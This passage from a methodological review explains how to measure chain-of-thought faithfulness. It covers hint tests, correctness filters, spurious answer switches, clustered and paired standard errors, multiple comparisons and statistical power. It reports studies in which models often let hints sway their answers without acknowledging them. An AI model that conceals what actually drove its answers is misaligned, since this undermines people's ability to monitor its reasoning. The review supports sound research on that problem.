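Human judgments allow a similar comparison outside arithmetic. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed 1,303 chains of thought from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which annotators judged the faithfulness of individual responses. The responses came from four models and covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

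Annotators labelled 682 of 789 correct responses faithful, or 86.4%, compared with 281 of 514 wrong ones, or 54.7%. The rate for all responses is 73.9%, so scoring only the correct ones would raise it by 12.5 points. That gap is larger than in any of Pan and Pan's runs, though annotators may be more willing to call reasoning unfaithful when it leads to a wrong answer.

The benchmark's documentation had reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it to filter responses would have reported 54.7% as the correct-only rate. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the benchmark's maintainers later corrected the documentation.

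Filtering can also change how well an automatic measure works. One measure in the benchmark removes each reasoning step and records how much the probability of the model's answer changes, assuming that larger changes indicate faithful reasoning. Among correct answers, a response that annotators called faithful outscored an unfaithful one in only about a third of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Among wrong answers, the measure was close to chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing.

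### Models of unequal accuracy

A correctness filter can create a difference between two equally faithful models. Suppose that half of the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that two models both give faithful reasoning on 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. Also suppose that, within each group, faithfulness is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Only their accuracy differs:

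| | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions | Faithfulness rate, all answers | Faithfulness rate, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 95% | 85% | 60% | 61% |
| Small model | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |

The small model appears nine points more faithful because three-quarters of its correct answers are to easy questions, compared with just over half of the large model's. Testing both models on the same questions doesn't prevent this, because each model's score leaves out the questions it got wrong.

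The order of Pan and Pan's four models changes in a similar way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest rate for all answers, nearly five points above GLM-5.3, but among correct answers it falls to third, slightly below GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The differences among these three models are small compared with their uncertainty, so the new order may not be real, but the filter can still remove an apparent lead.

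Pan and Pan also constructed a much larger reversal in a simulation, where two models had full rates of 45.0% and 70.0% but correct-only rates of 50.4% and 30.8%. The reversal required a model that reasons faithfully to be almost always wrong unless it also has a shortcut to the answer. When Pan and Pan raised such a model's chance of being right without a shortcut from 0.1% to 10%, reversals fell from 40.6% of the simulated cases to 3 in 39,999. They detected no shortcut use in their main runs, so there is little reason to expect such extreme reversals in similar tests.

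They advise scoring every response when the test allows it. Otherwise, researchers should state their filter and report both rates if they can estimate them. Researchers comparing models could also use only the questions that all the models answered correctly. This removes the difference in question mix, but the result applies mainly to questions that the weakest model can answer.

### Answers that would have switched anyway

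Influence filters can also count answers that changed for reasons other than the hint. Suppose a model answers D to the television question in 85% of runs and B in 9%, and a hint toward B has no effect on it. In about 8% of pairs of runs (0.91 × 0.09), the model will still give something other than B without the hint and B with it. A hint test would count each of these pairs as influenced.

The effect on the faithfulness rate depends on how common these spurious cases are. If 20% of a model's answers switch to the hinted option, and 3% would have done so anyway, then 3 out of every 20 counted cases are spurious, or 15%. The general formula is

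observed rate = true rate × (1 − q) + m × q,

where q is the spurious share and m is the share of spurious cases that the classifier labels faithful. If the true rate is 80% and no spurious case mentions the hint, the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. With only 1% of answers switching spontaneously, q falls to 5% and the observed rate is 76%.

Spurious cases might not always lower the score, because a model can discuss a hint that did not affect its answer, and a lenient classifier may give it credit. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a stricter rule and gave credit only when the response said that the hint had influenced the answer. Even so, only 63% of DeepSeek-R1's statements that a professor's opinion had influenced its answer came from responses whose answer had switched. Assuming that m is zero therefore gives the largest downward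 bias.

Chua and Evans also measured how often answers changed without a hint, by adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the temperature set to zero. Between 1.1% and 4.2% of answers changed, depending on the model. The table below compares this baseline with the results for the professor's opinion. The correction is calculated as if every baseline change were to the hinted option and m were zero, which makes it as large as possible for these estimates.

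| Reasoning model | Changed with neutral phrase | Switched to professor's answer | Largest spurious share | Reported faithfulness rate | Rate after largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 7% | 59% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.4% | 8.1% | 17% | 68% | 82% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.0% | 15.4% | 26% | 47% | 63% |

The reported rates for DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller QwQ model differ by 12 points, but this correction almost eliminates the difference. A more realistic assumption is that spontaneous changes are spread evenly over the three other options. Only a third of them would then match the hint, giving corrected rates of about 61% and 51%. The baselines are uncertain (4.0% has a margin of 1.8 points), so these figures indicate how large the problem could be but are not better estimates of faithfulness.

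Spontaneous switches distort the results most for weak hints, which cause few real switches. If 3% of answers in Young's study would have switched anyway, up to 28% of the switches counted for the consistency hint would be spurious, because only 11% of answers switched. For the unauthorized-access hint, where 54% switched, the share would be under 6%. Correcting for this would raise the faithfulness rate from 35.5% to about 49% for the consistency hint and from 79.4% to about 84% for the unauthorized-access hint, so most of the difference between them would remain.

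### How stable answers are

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods that let models improve themselves, ran one model twice on the same prompts at temperature zero and with the same random seed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 15 of 200 outcomes differed (7.5%). On a harder set, 220 of 1,163 differed (19%). On one geometry problem, the two responses were identical for the first 1,523 characters but ended in different answers.

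One cause is the way providers run models. According to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), results can vary when a server processes requests in batches or when a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to different parts of the network. These small variations matter most when two options are almost equally likely. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes the variation that remains at temperature zero as limited to those few items. A weak hint could also change the answer most easily on these items, so spurious and real switches may be concentrated there.

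Small models can answer much less consistently than larger ones. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99%.

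These percentages do not directly show how often models switch answers spontaneously in hint tests. Pinhanez and colleagues used some randomness, while most hint tests use a temperature of zero. The models in their study also gave the answer before any explanation. Model size was not the only factor in consistency, since one small model fine-tuned on medical data was consistent on 96% of questions in a medical test.

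Still, a difference in stability could make a small model look less faithful than a large one. If the small model had the earlier example's observed rate of 68%, with 3% spontaneous switching, and the large model had the 76% rate, with 1%, a study would report an eight-point difference even though both models acknowledge 80% of the hints that influence them. Testing more questions would make this false difference look more certain.

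The small model's lower accuracy can also change which questions count, because a model that already chose the hinted option cannot switch to it. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, this excludes about 11% of questions for OLMo-3-7B-Think (67.7% accuracy in Young's study) and 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (90.9%).

### Repeated runs without the hint

Researchers can measure spontaneous switching by running each question twice without the hint and recording how often the second run gives the option that the hint would have named when the first run did not. Young compared a single unhinted run for each model and question with all six hinted runs, so one unusual answer in the unhinted run could produce several spurious cases. A second unhinted run of every question would have increased the total number of runs by about 14%.

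One extra run corrects only roughly for spontaneous switching. With 498 questions and a spontaneous switching rate of 3%, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. If 20% of answers switch with the hint, the spurious share of those switches could be from about 8% to 22%. More runs of the same questions narrow this range, and a version with neutral text in place of the hint can also capture switches that any added text would cause.

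Finding the individual questions on which a hint works takes many more runs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model answer each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. If a hint had no effect and the model chose the hinted answer 10% of the time, chance would produce such an increase on fewer than 1% of questions with 100 runs of each version, and on about 12% with ten.

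Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, used ten random seeds per case to study whether models stick to geographic information in the prompt, a different kind of faithfulness. Ten runs can show whether a behaviour recurs but are too few to measure a small change on one question.

*CRoS* reduces spurious cases without repeated runs by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance. A study could instead keep only multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way in every unhinted run, but that would exclude questions on which the model is unsure, where hints probably have the most effect. The resulting faithfulness rate would therefore apply only to hints strong enough to change a stable answer.

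## When a difference exceeds sampling error

In Young's hint test, the faithfulness rate was 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B. Even if two models were equally faithful, their measured rates would usually differ slightly by chance, and the standard error of the difference is the typical size of such a gap. The basic formula for it assumes that responses are independent. Responses in hint tests rarely are, so the formula needs corrections, some of which increase the standard error while others decrease it.

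### The basic formula

For two sets of independent responses, Miller combines the standard errors of the two rates as

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ),

and divides the observed difference by the result to get a z-score. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of studies, and researchers conventionally call a difference outside that range statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

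Young's companion paper gives 769 influenced cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 997 for OLMo-3.1-32B. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

- GPT-OSS-120B: √(0.849 × 0.151 / 769) = 1.29
- OLMo-3.1-32B: √(0.810 × 0.190 / 997) = 1.24
- Difference: √(1.29² + 1.24²) = 1.79

The difference of 3.9 points therefore has a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 7.4 points.

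The difference between the two models exceeds sampling error even though their separate intervals, 82.4% to 87.4% and 78.6% to 83.4%, overlap. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, because the standard error of the difference (1.79) is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors (2.53).

The same calculation for OLMo-3-7B (56.9% of 580) and QwQ-32B (56.3% of 982) gives a difference of 0.6 points, a standard error of 2.6 and a z of 0.2. The data provide no evidence that these models differ in faithfulness, but either could still be several points ahead, since the interval runs from −4.5 to 5.7 points.

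### Small counts and extreme rates

The simple formula is also unreliable for differences when counts are small and rates are extreme. Suppose one model acknowledges the hint in 20 of 20 influenced cases and another in 16 of 20. The formula gives a standard error of zero for the first model, so the 20-point difference has a z of 2.2 and an interval from 2 to 38 points.

A better interval uses the Wilson limits of each rate. Bowyer and colleagues point to a method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998. If d is the difference between rates p_A and p_B, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each, the interval for the difference is

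lower limit = d − √( (p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² )

upper limit = d + √( (u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)² ).

For 20 of 20 against 16 of 20, this interval runs from just below zero to 42 points, so the result is borderline.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small samples, partly because standard software libraries lack Newcombe's method. The Bayesian method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the counts. In this example, it gives a 97.6% probability that the first model has the higher true rate. Unlike a p-value, this is the probability that one model is more faithful than the other, though it depends on the starting assumption.

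The correction matters little for Young's overall rates. Newcombe's interval for the difference between GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B is 0.3 to 7.4 points, almost the same as before. The correction matters more for a single model's rate under a single hint, which rests on fewer cases. If the consistency-hint rates of GPT-OSS-120B (16.7%) and Step-3.5-Flash (13.9%) came from 9 of 54 and 5 of 36 cases, the interval for their difference would be −14 to 17 points.

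More recent simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cover samples of 15 to 100. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and advises against bootstrapping at these sizes. None of the bootstrap intervals tested reached 95% coverage on yes-or-no data from two models that answered the same questions, even with 100 questions. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for samples smaller than 15.

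### Several cases from one question

Young put each question to a model once with each of five text hints, all pointing to the same wrong option, so one question can supply up to five influenced cases. These cases may be similar. For example, if a model cannot construct a plausible argument for the wrong option, it may have to cite the hint every time. Five similar cases provide less information than five cases from different questions.

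Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Let s be 1 for a faithful response and 0 for an unfaithful one, and let p be the overall rate. Then

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − p)(s_j − p),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses to the same question. If two responses tend to be on the same side of the average, their product is usually positive and the standard error grows. If responses to the same question are unrelated, the products cancel out and the basic formula remains.

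Suppose every question supplies m cases and the correlation between their labels is ρ. There are then n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds ρp(1 − p) on average, so the formula simplifies to

SE_clustered = SE × √( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

With 2.5 cases per question and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is √1.45, or 1.20. The standard error of the difference between GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from 1.8 to 2.2 points, and z falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The interval becomes −0.3 to 8.1 points, which includes zero.

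Both inputs are assumptions, but 2.5 cases per question is close to what Young's counts imply. Hints influenced GPT-OSS-120B in 31% of its 2,490 runs with text hints and OLMo-3.1-32B in 40%. If the five hints worked equally often and independently, each influenced case would share its question with an average of 1.2 others for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.6 for OLMo, for totals of 2.2 and 2.6 cases per question.

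The correlation is harder to judge. Miller measured the effect of clustering on accuracy in three tests, and the size of each effect implies an approximate correlation if all groups are the same size:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ basic standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.3 |
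| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.1 |

MGSM is the closest match to Young's design because it presents the same problem in different languages, much as Young presents the same question with different hints. The correlation could still differ between faithfulness labels and accuracy. Models acknowledge some hints far more often than others, which makes cases from the same question less alike and could push the correlation below 0.3. For the comparison between GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B, z falls below 1.96 if the correlation is above about 0.15. Young released the label of every case, so other researchers could calculate the correlation.

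Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors were too small in simulations with up to 100 questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage throughout. Young's 498 questions are well above 100, but the five or so questions per MMLU subject are far below it.

### Two models on the same questions

Clustering widens the interval for a difference, but testing two models on the same questions can narrow it. If some questions make every model more likely to acknowledge a hint, a sample with many such questions raises both rates and leaves the difference between them largely unchanged. Miller's formula for a paired comparison subtracts this shared part:

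SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. At r = 0.5, two models with equal standard errors have a paired standard error no larger than that of either model alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that this was a good rule of thumb for most of the tests. A negative correlation would have the opposite effect and make the paired interval wider.

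Young's data include a fully paired comparison between two classifiers, not two models. Both labelled the same 2,829 influenced cases from the grader hint, which tells the model what answer an automated grading system expects. One classified 80.6% of the cases as faithful and the other 77.7%. Treating the two sets of labels as separate samples gives a z of 2.7 for the 2.9-point difference.

But the classifiers agreed on 2,286 of the cases, so only the other 543 contribute to the difference. The first classifier alone called 313 of these faithful, and the second alone called 230 faithful. McNemar's test, which Young uses, compares those two counts:

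z = (313 − 230) / √(313 + 230) = 3.6.

Results from two models in a hint test can be only partly paired, because hints influence the models on different questions. Young found that models switched to the hinted answer in between 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B) of hinted runs. Young gave GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B the same 2,490 combinations of a question and a text hint. If the two models switched independently, both would have switched on only about 308 of them.

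Using only the shared cases would make the comparison less precise. If the correlation between the models' labels is 0.3, the standard error is about 2.5 points for the 308 pairs, compared with 1.8 for the basic formula applied to all the cases. The result would also apply only to questions where both models follow the hint. The counterfactual test by Mayne and colleagues avoids this problem because it scores every model on the same 7,000 pairs of records.

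A better approach keeps all the cases and subtracts the covariance that comes from shared questions, which can offset some of the effect of clustering. Suppose the number of influenced cases one model has on a question is unrelated to the number the other has. Then z for GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from 1.8 to 1.9 if the two models' labels on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, and to 2.1 if the correlation is 0.2. The difference is significant again at 2.1, so whether it passes the conventional threshold depends on correlations that neither of Young's papers reports.

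For paired samples of 15 to 100, Arawjo recommends an interval by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price that adds one imaginary case to the count of each kind of disagreement. Suppose hints influence two models on the same 20 questions. Only the first model is faithful on five of them, and there are no questions on which only the second is faithful. The simple paired interval for the 25-point difference is 6 to 44 points, while the Bonett–Price interval is 1 to 44. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

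### Repeated runs

A model may acknowledge a hint in one run and omit it in the next, so some of the chance error comes from the model's own variation and the rest from the choice of questions. With n questions and K runs of each, Miller's analysis gives

standard error = √( ( V_questions + V_runs / K ) / n ).

V_questions is the variance of the true rate across questions, and V_runs is the average variance of a single run around its question's true rate. Extra runs of each question reduce only the part of the sampling error that comes from V_runs.

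In one of Miller's examples, the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes V_questions 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. Applied to faithfulness with 100 questions, this gives:

| Runs per question | Total responses | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |

Four hundred questions with one run each would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of runs on 100 questions would give. Treating the 1,000 responses in the fourth row as independent would give 1.6 points, half the correct figure. In a hint test, the number of counted runs also varies by question. Clustering the runs by question accounts for this.

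Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons, which already cancel out the question difficulty that both models share. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracy near 50% would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang measures only correctness and does not correct for clustering. Hint tests probably gain less because their pairing is incomplete.

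Some researchers run a test several times and report the variation between the overall scores as its uncertainty. Wang warns that this measures only the variation in the model's answers, since every run uses the same questions. If a model gave identical answers each time, its score would appear to have no uncertainty, even on a test with only 20 questions.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either. Suppose that at temperature zero a model always does what it would otherwise do most often. In Miller's example, every true rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below becomes 0%. V_runs falls to zero, but V_questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for 100 questions stays at 5.0 points however many runs the researcher adds. The overall rate can also change, because a model that usually acknowledges a hint would appear to do so every time. Wang found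 a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

### Sixty-six comparisons

Twelve models form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2). If all the models were equally faithful, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. A researcher who chose one pair before seeing the data could use the usual threshold of 1.96, but Young did not preregister any comparisons. Someone who looks through the results for notable gaps is in effect making all 66 comparisons.

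The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 66 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.00076, which requires a z of about 3.4. Holm's procedure also limits the chance of any false positive to 5% but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next smallest with 0.05/65, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

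In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to published MMLU scores for nine models, which form 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each comparison used 14,042 questions. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and all would have been significant under the basic formula without correction. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so could not pair the models by question. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

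Arawjo recommends methods that account for how comparisons are related. Shaffer's procedure, for example, uses the fact that if two models differ, a third model cannot be equal to both. This rules out some combinations of results and allows less strict thresholds.

In Young's data, 59 of the 66 differences have a z above 1.96 by the basic formula, and 53 pass Holm's procedure. If every model has 2.5 cases per question and a within-question correlation of 0.3, about 47 pass. The table shows some of these comparisons, and its last column uses Holm's procedure with the clustered standard errors but does not adjust for pairing.

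| Models compared | Difference, in points | z, basic | z, clustered | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Seed-1.6-Flash | 50.2 | 22.6 | 18.8 | Yes |
| OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B and QwQ-32B | 12.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS-120B | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | No |
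| MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | No |
| OLMo-3-7B and QwQ-32B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The results support the broad pattern but not most of the exact ranking. Of the 11 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, only the last, which puts Seed-1.6-Flash 16.6 points below QwQ-32B, is significant after both corrections. Young cites the gap between MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B as a sign that training matters more than scale, but chance could explain it. The difference between OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B, two dense models with 32 billion parameters each, is much stronger evidence that models of the same size can differ.

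All of these calculations assume that the judge model's labels are correct. With Young's other main classifier, GPT-OSS-120B leads OLMo-3.1-32B by 22.8 points instead of 3.9, a change far larger than the sampling error.

The 50-point difference between the highest and lowest observed rates exceeds sampling error under any plausible amount of clustering. Even if every question contributed five cases with identical labels, z would still be about 10. The true difference may be slightly smaller, because chance probably raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest. A stricter interval, adjusted for clustering and widened to cover all 66 comparisons at once, runs from 41 to 59 points.

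Some differences between hints also exceed sampling error. Models acknowledged the consistency hint in 35.5% of 650 influenced cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9% of 2,034, which gives a z of 8.4. Clustering may be stronger here because each question can supply cases from up to 12 models, but z is still about 6 if the variance is doubled. By contrast, the rates for the unauthorized-access hint (79.4%) and the grader hint (77.7%) differ by only 1.7 points, with a z of 1.6 before any correction for clustering.

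## Statistical power and the smallest detectable difference

A study can miss a difference that exists, which is called a false negative. If two models have true faithfulness rates of 50% and 60%, and a study has 100 counted responses from each, the observed difference will be too small to be statistically significant about 70% of the time.

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Here it is about 30%, and it would be higher for a larger difference. The smallest detectable difference, which many papers call the minimum detectable effect, is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. At 80% power, a study misses a true difference of that size one time in five.

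### Counted responses and prompts

The required sample size follows from the standard error (SE) of a difference and the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true difference d, and 80% of them fall above d − 0.84 × SE. Power is therefore 80% when that point sits exactly at the threshold:

d − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, or d = 2.80 × SE.

With n counted responses from each of two models, and true rates p₁ and p₂, the squared standard error is ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / n. Solving for n gives

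n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For rates of 50% and 70%, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 91 responses per model. The last column of the table converts counted responses to prompts for a hint that influences a quarter of answers.

| True rates | Difference, in points | Counted responses per model | Hinted prompts per model |
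|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 40 | 17 | 68 |
| 50% and 80% | 30 | 36 | 144 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 91 | 364 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 385 | 1,540 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 | about 1,560 | about 6,250 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 | 197 | 788 |
| 80% and 85% | 5 | 903 | about 3,600 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. Collecting 385 influenced cases from separate questions takes about 3,080 runs per model, including the unhinted run of each question. In Young's study, the consistency hint had an influence rate of 11% and the unauthorized-access hint had a rate of 54%. Collecting 385 cases would take about 3,500 hinted prompts at the lower rate and about 710 at the higher one.

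The table assumes independent responses and a single comparison. If clustering raises the standard error by a factor of 1.2, the required sample size rises from 385 to about 560. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning around the number of independent units instead of the number of responses. Testing all 66 pairs of 12 models with a Bonferroni correction would raise the required sample size from 385 to about 870, even without clustering.

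The n in the formula is the size of each group, and using the total instead changes the result. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional stories sway model decisions, gives two smallest detectable differences for the same 14,618 responses, 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 in a figure caption. The formula gives 1.6 if each group has 14,618 responses and 2.2 if the 14,618 are split evenly between two groups.

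Researchers can also fix the sample size and solve for the smallest detectable difference. Young had an average of 856 influenced cases per model, enough to distinguish 70% from 76% before allowing for clustering. Ten of the 11 gaps between adjacent models in Young's ranking are smaller than 6 points. With about 54 cases per model under the consistency hint, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 26 points.

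Pairing and repeated runs can lower these figures. In an example by Miller, two models answer the same 198 questions, which is also the number in GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Young used. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. In another of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, even with no variation between runs.

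### Projections from a pilot

Pan and Pan are among the few faithfulness researchers to publish a power analysis. Before their larger runs, they used pilots of 100 arithmetic problems to estimate how many problems they would need to detect the selection gap (the faithfulness rate among correct answers minus the rate among all answers).

| Model | Pilot gap, in points | Projected power at 100 problems | Projected problems for 80% power | Gap in larger run |
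|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.8 | 0.25 | about 400 | 7.4 (1,000 problems) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8 | 0.09 | about 1,800 | 6.0 (300 problems) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.6 | 0.06 | more than 5,000 | No larger run |

A power of 0.06 is barely above the 5% rate at which the test would report a difference if none existed.

The published interval for the GLM-5.3 pilot, −1.5 to 19.1 points, provides a check on the first row. Dividing its width of 20.6 points by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of about 5.3, so the pilot gap of 8.8 points is 1.67 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were also 8.8 points, power at 100 problems would be about 0.39 rather than 0.25, and reaching 80% power would take 100 × (2.80 / 1.67)², or about 280 problems, rather than 400.

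Pan and Pan's other figures support the same conclusion. Pan and Pan project that an 8.8-point gap would have an interval of 2.85 to 14.75 at 300 problems, which implies a power of about 0.83. For GLM-5.2, the reported interval of −3.4 to 6.6 implies that the power at 100 problems is about 0.10 and that about 2,000 would be needed, well below 5,000.

The choice of test may explain part of the discrepancy. Pan and Pan simulated the projections but do not name the test they used on the simulated data. Elsewhere they use two versions of the chi-squared test, which checks whether two yes-or-no outcomes are related. One version includes Yates's correction, which requires a larger difference for significance. If half of 100 answers are correct, the correction lowers the power for an 8.8-point gap from a little over 40% to about 35%, which is too small a drop to explain a power of 0.25 by itself.

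Simulation is still a good way to plan a study, as long as it uses the test the researchers will run on the real data. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) does this by adding an effect of known size to simulated data, running the study's exact analysis 1,000 times and counting the significant results. The closed formula, like the simple interval for a rate, is least reliable for small samples, such as the one of 17 in the first row of the sample-size table. In the setting of *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), the textbook formula was miscalibrated at the sample sizes it gave.

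The uncertainty in the pilot gap is a larger problem. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, and the GLM-5.3 pilot was compatible with almost any gap from zero to 19 points. Detecting a true gap of 4 points would take about 1,400 problems and detecting one of 15 points about 100, so the projection of 400 is far less certain than it looks.

Planners can avoid this by choosing the difference on other grounds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the smallest difference that would change a decision, rather than the one researchers hope to report. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the researchers took the average effect and its spread from a pilot but chose the target themselves, a 25% reduction in how far a model shifts people's opinions. Their simulations showed that they needed 500 people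 per group for 90% power. They admit that they had no scientific justification for 25%, but readers can at least see the target and disagree with it.

The gap was significant in both of the larger runs by Pan and Pan. For GLM-5.3, it was somewhat smaller than in the pilot (p < 0.0001). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached p = 0.046 with 300 problems, a sixth of the number projected to be needed. If that model's true gap were 3.8 points, as measured in the pilot, a run of that size would have had a power of only about 0.25. Either the true gap is larger or chance contributed to the significant result, and the interval of 0.2 to 11.8 points is consistent with both explanations.

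### Why significant results exaggerate

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash run also illustrates how low power can make significant estimates too large. With 300 problems, a gap had to reach about 5.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3.8 points, any significant estimate in the right direction must be at least 1.5 times the true gap. The average significant estimate would be about 7.6 points, twice the true gap.

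The same thing happens in comparisons between models. Suppose that the true rates are 50% and 55%:

| Counted responses per model | Power | Smallest significant difference, in points | Average significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 14 | 17 |
| 385 | 29% | 7 | 9 |
| 1,560 | 80% | 3.5 | 5.6 |

With 100 responses per model, a study can find this 5-point difference significant only if it overestimates the difference by a factor of nearly three or more. Between 3% and 4% of the significant results would favour the wrong model. This can happen even when researchers make no mistakes. If they mainly publish or emphasize significant results, readers will mostly see the overestimates and miss the studies that found a difference near 5 points.

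Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. Suppose that half of 200 comparisons have a true 5-point difference and half have none. With 100 responses per model, about 11 of the real differences reach significance, along with about 5 false positives, so nearly a third of the significant results are false. With 1,560 responses per model, about 80 of the real differences reach significance, still with about 5 false positives, so about 6% of the significant results are false.

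### Underpowered language experiments

Concern about power in language research predates reasoning models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined claims of progress on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then a standard measure. On SST-2, a GLUE test of 1,821 film-review excerpts, a new model needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but papers that claimed an improvement reported an average gain of 0.6 points. The average gain was also below the detectable size on two other small GLUE tests. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

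They also found small samples in human evaluations. Of 117 comparisons in papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 or fewer items. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. With typical variation between raters and items, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

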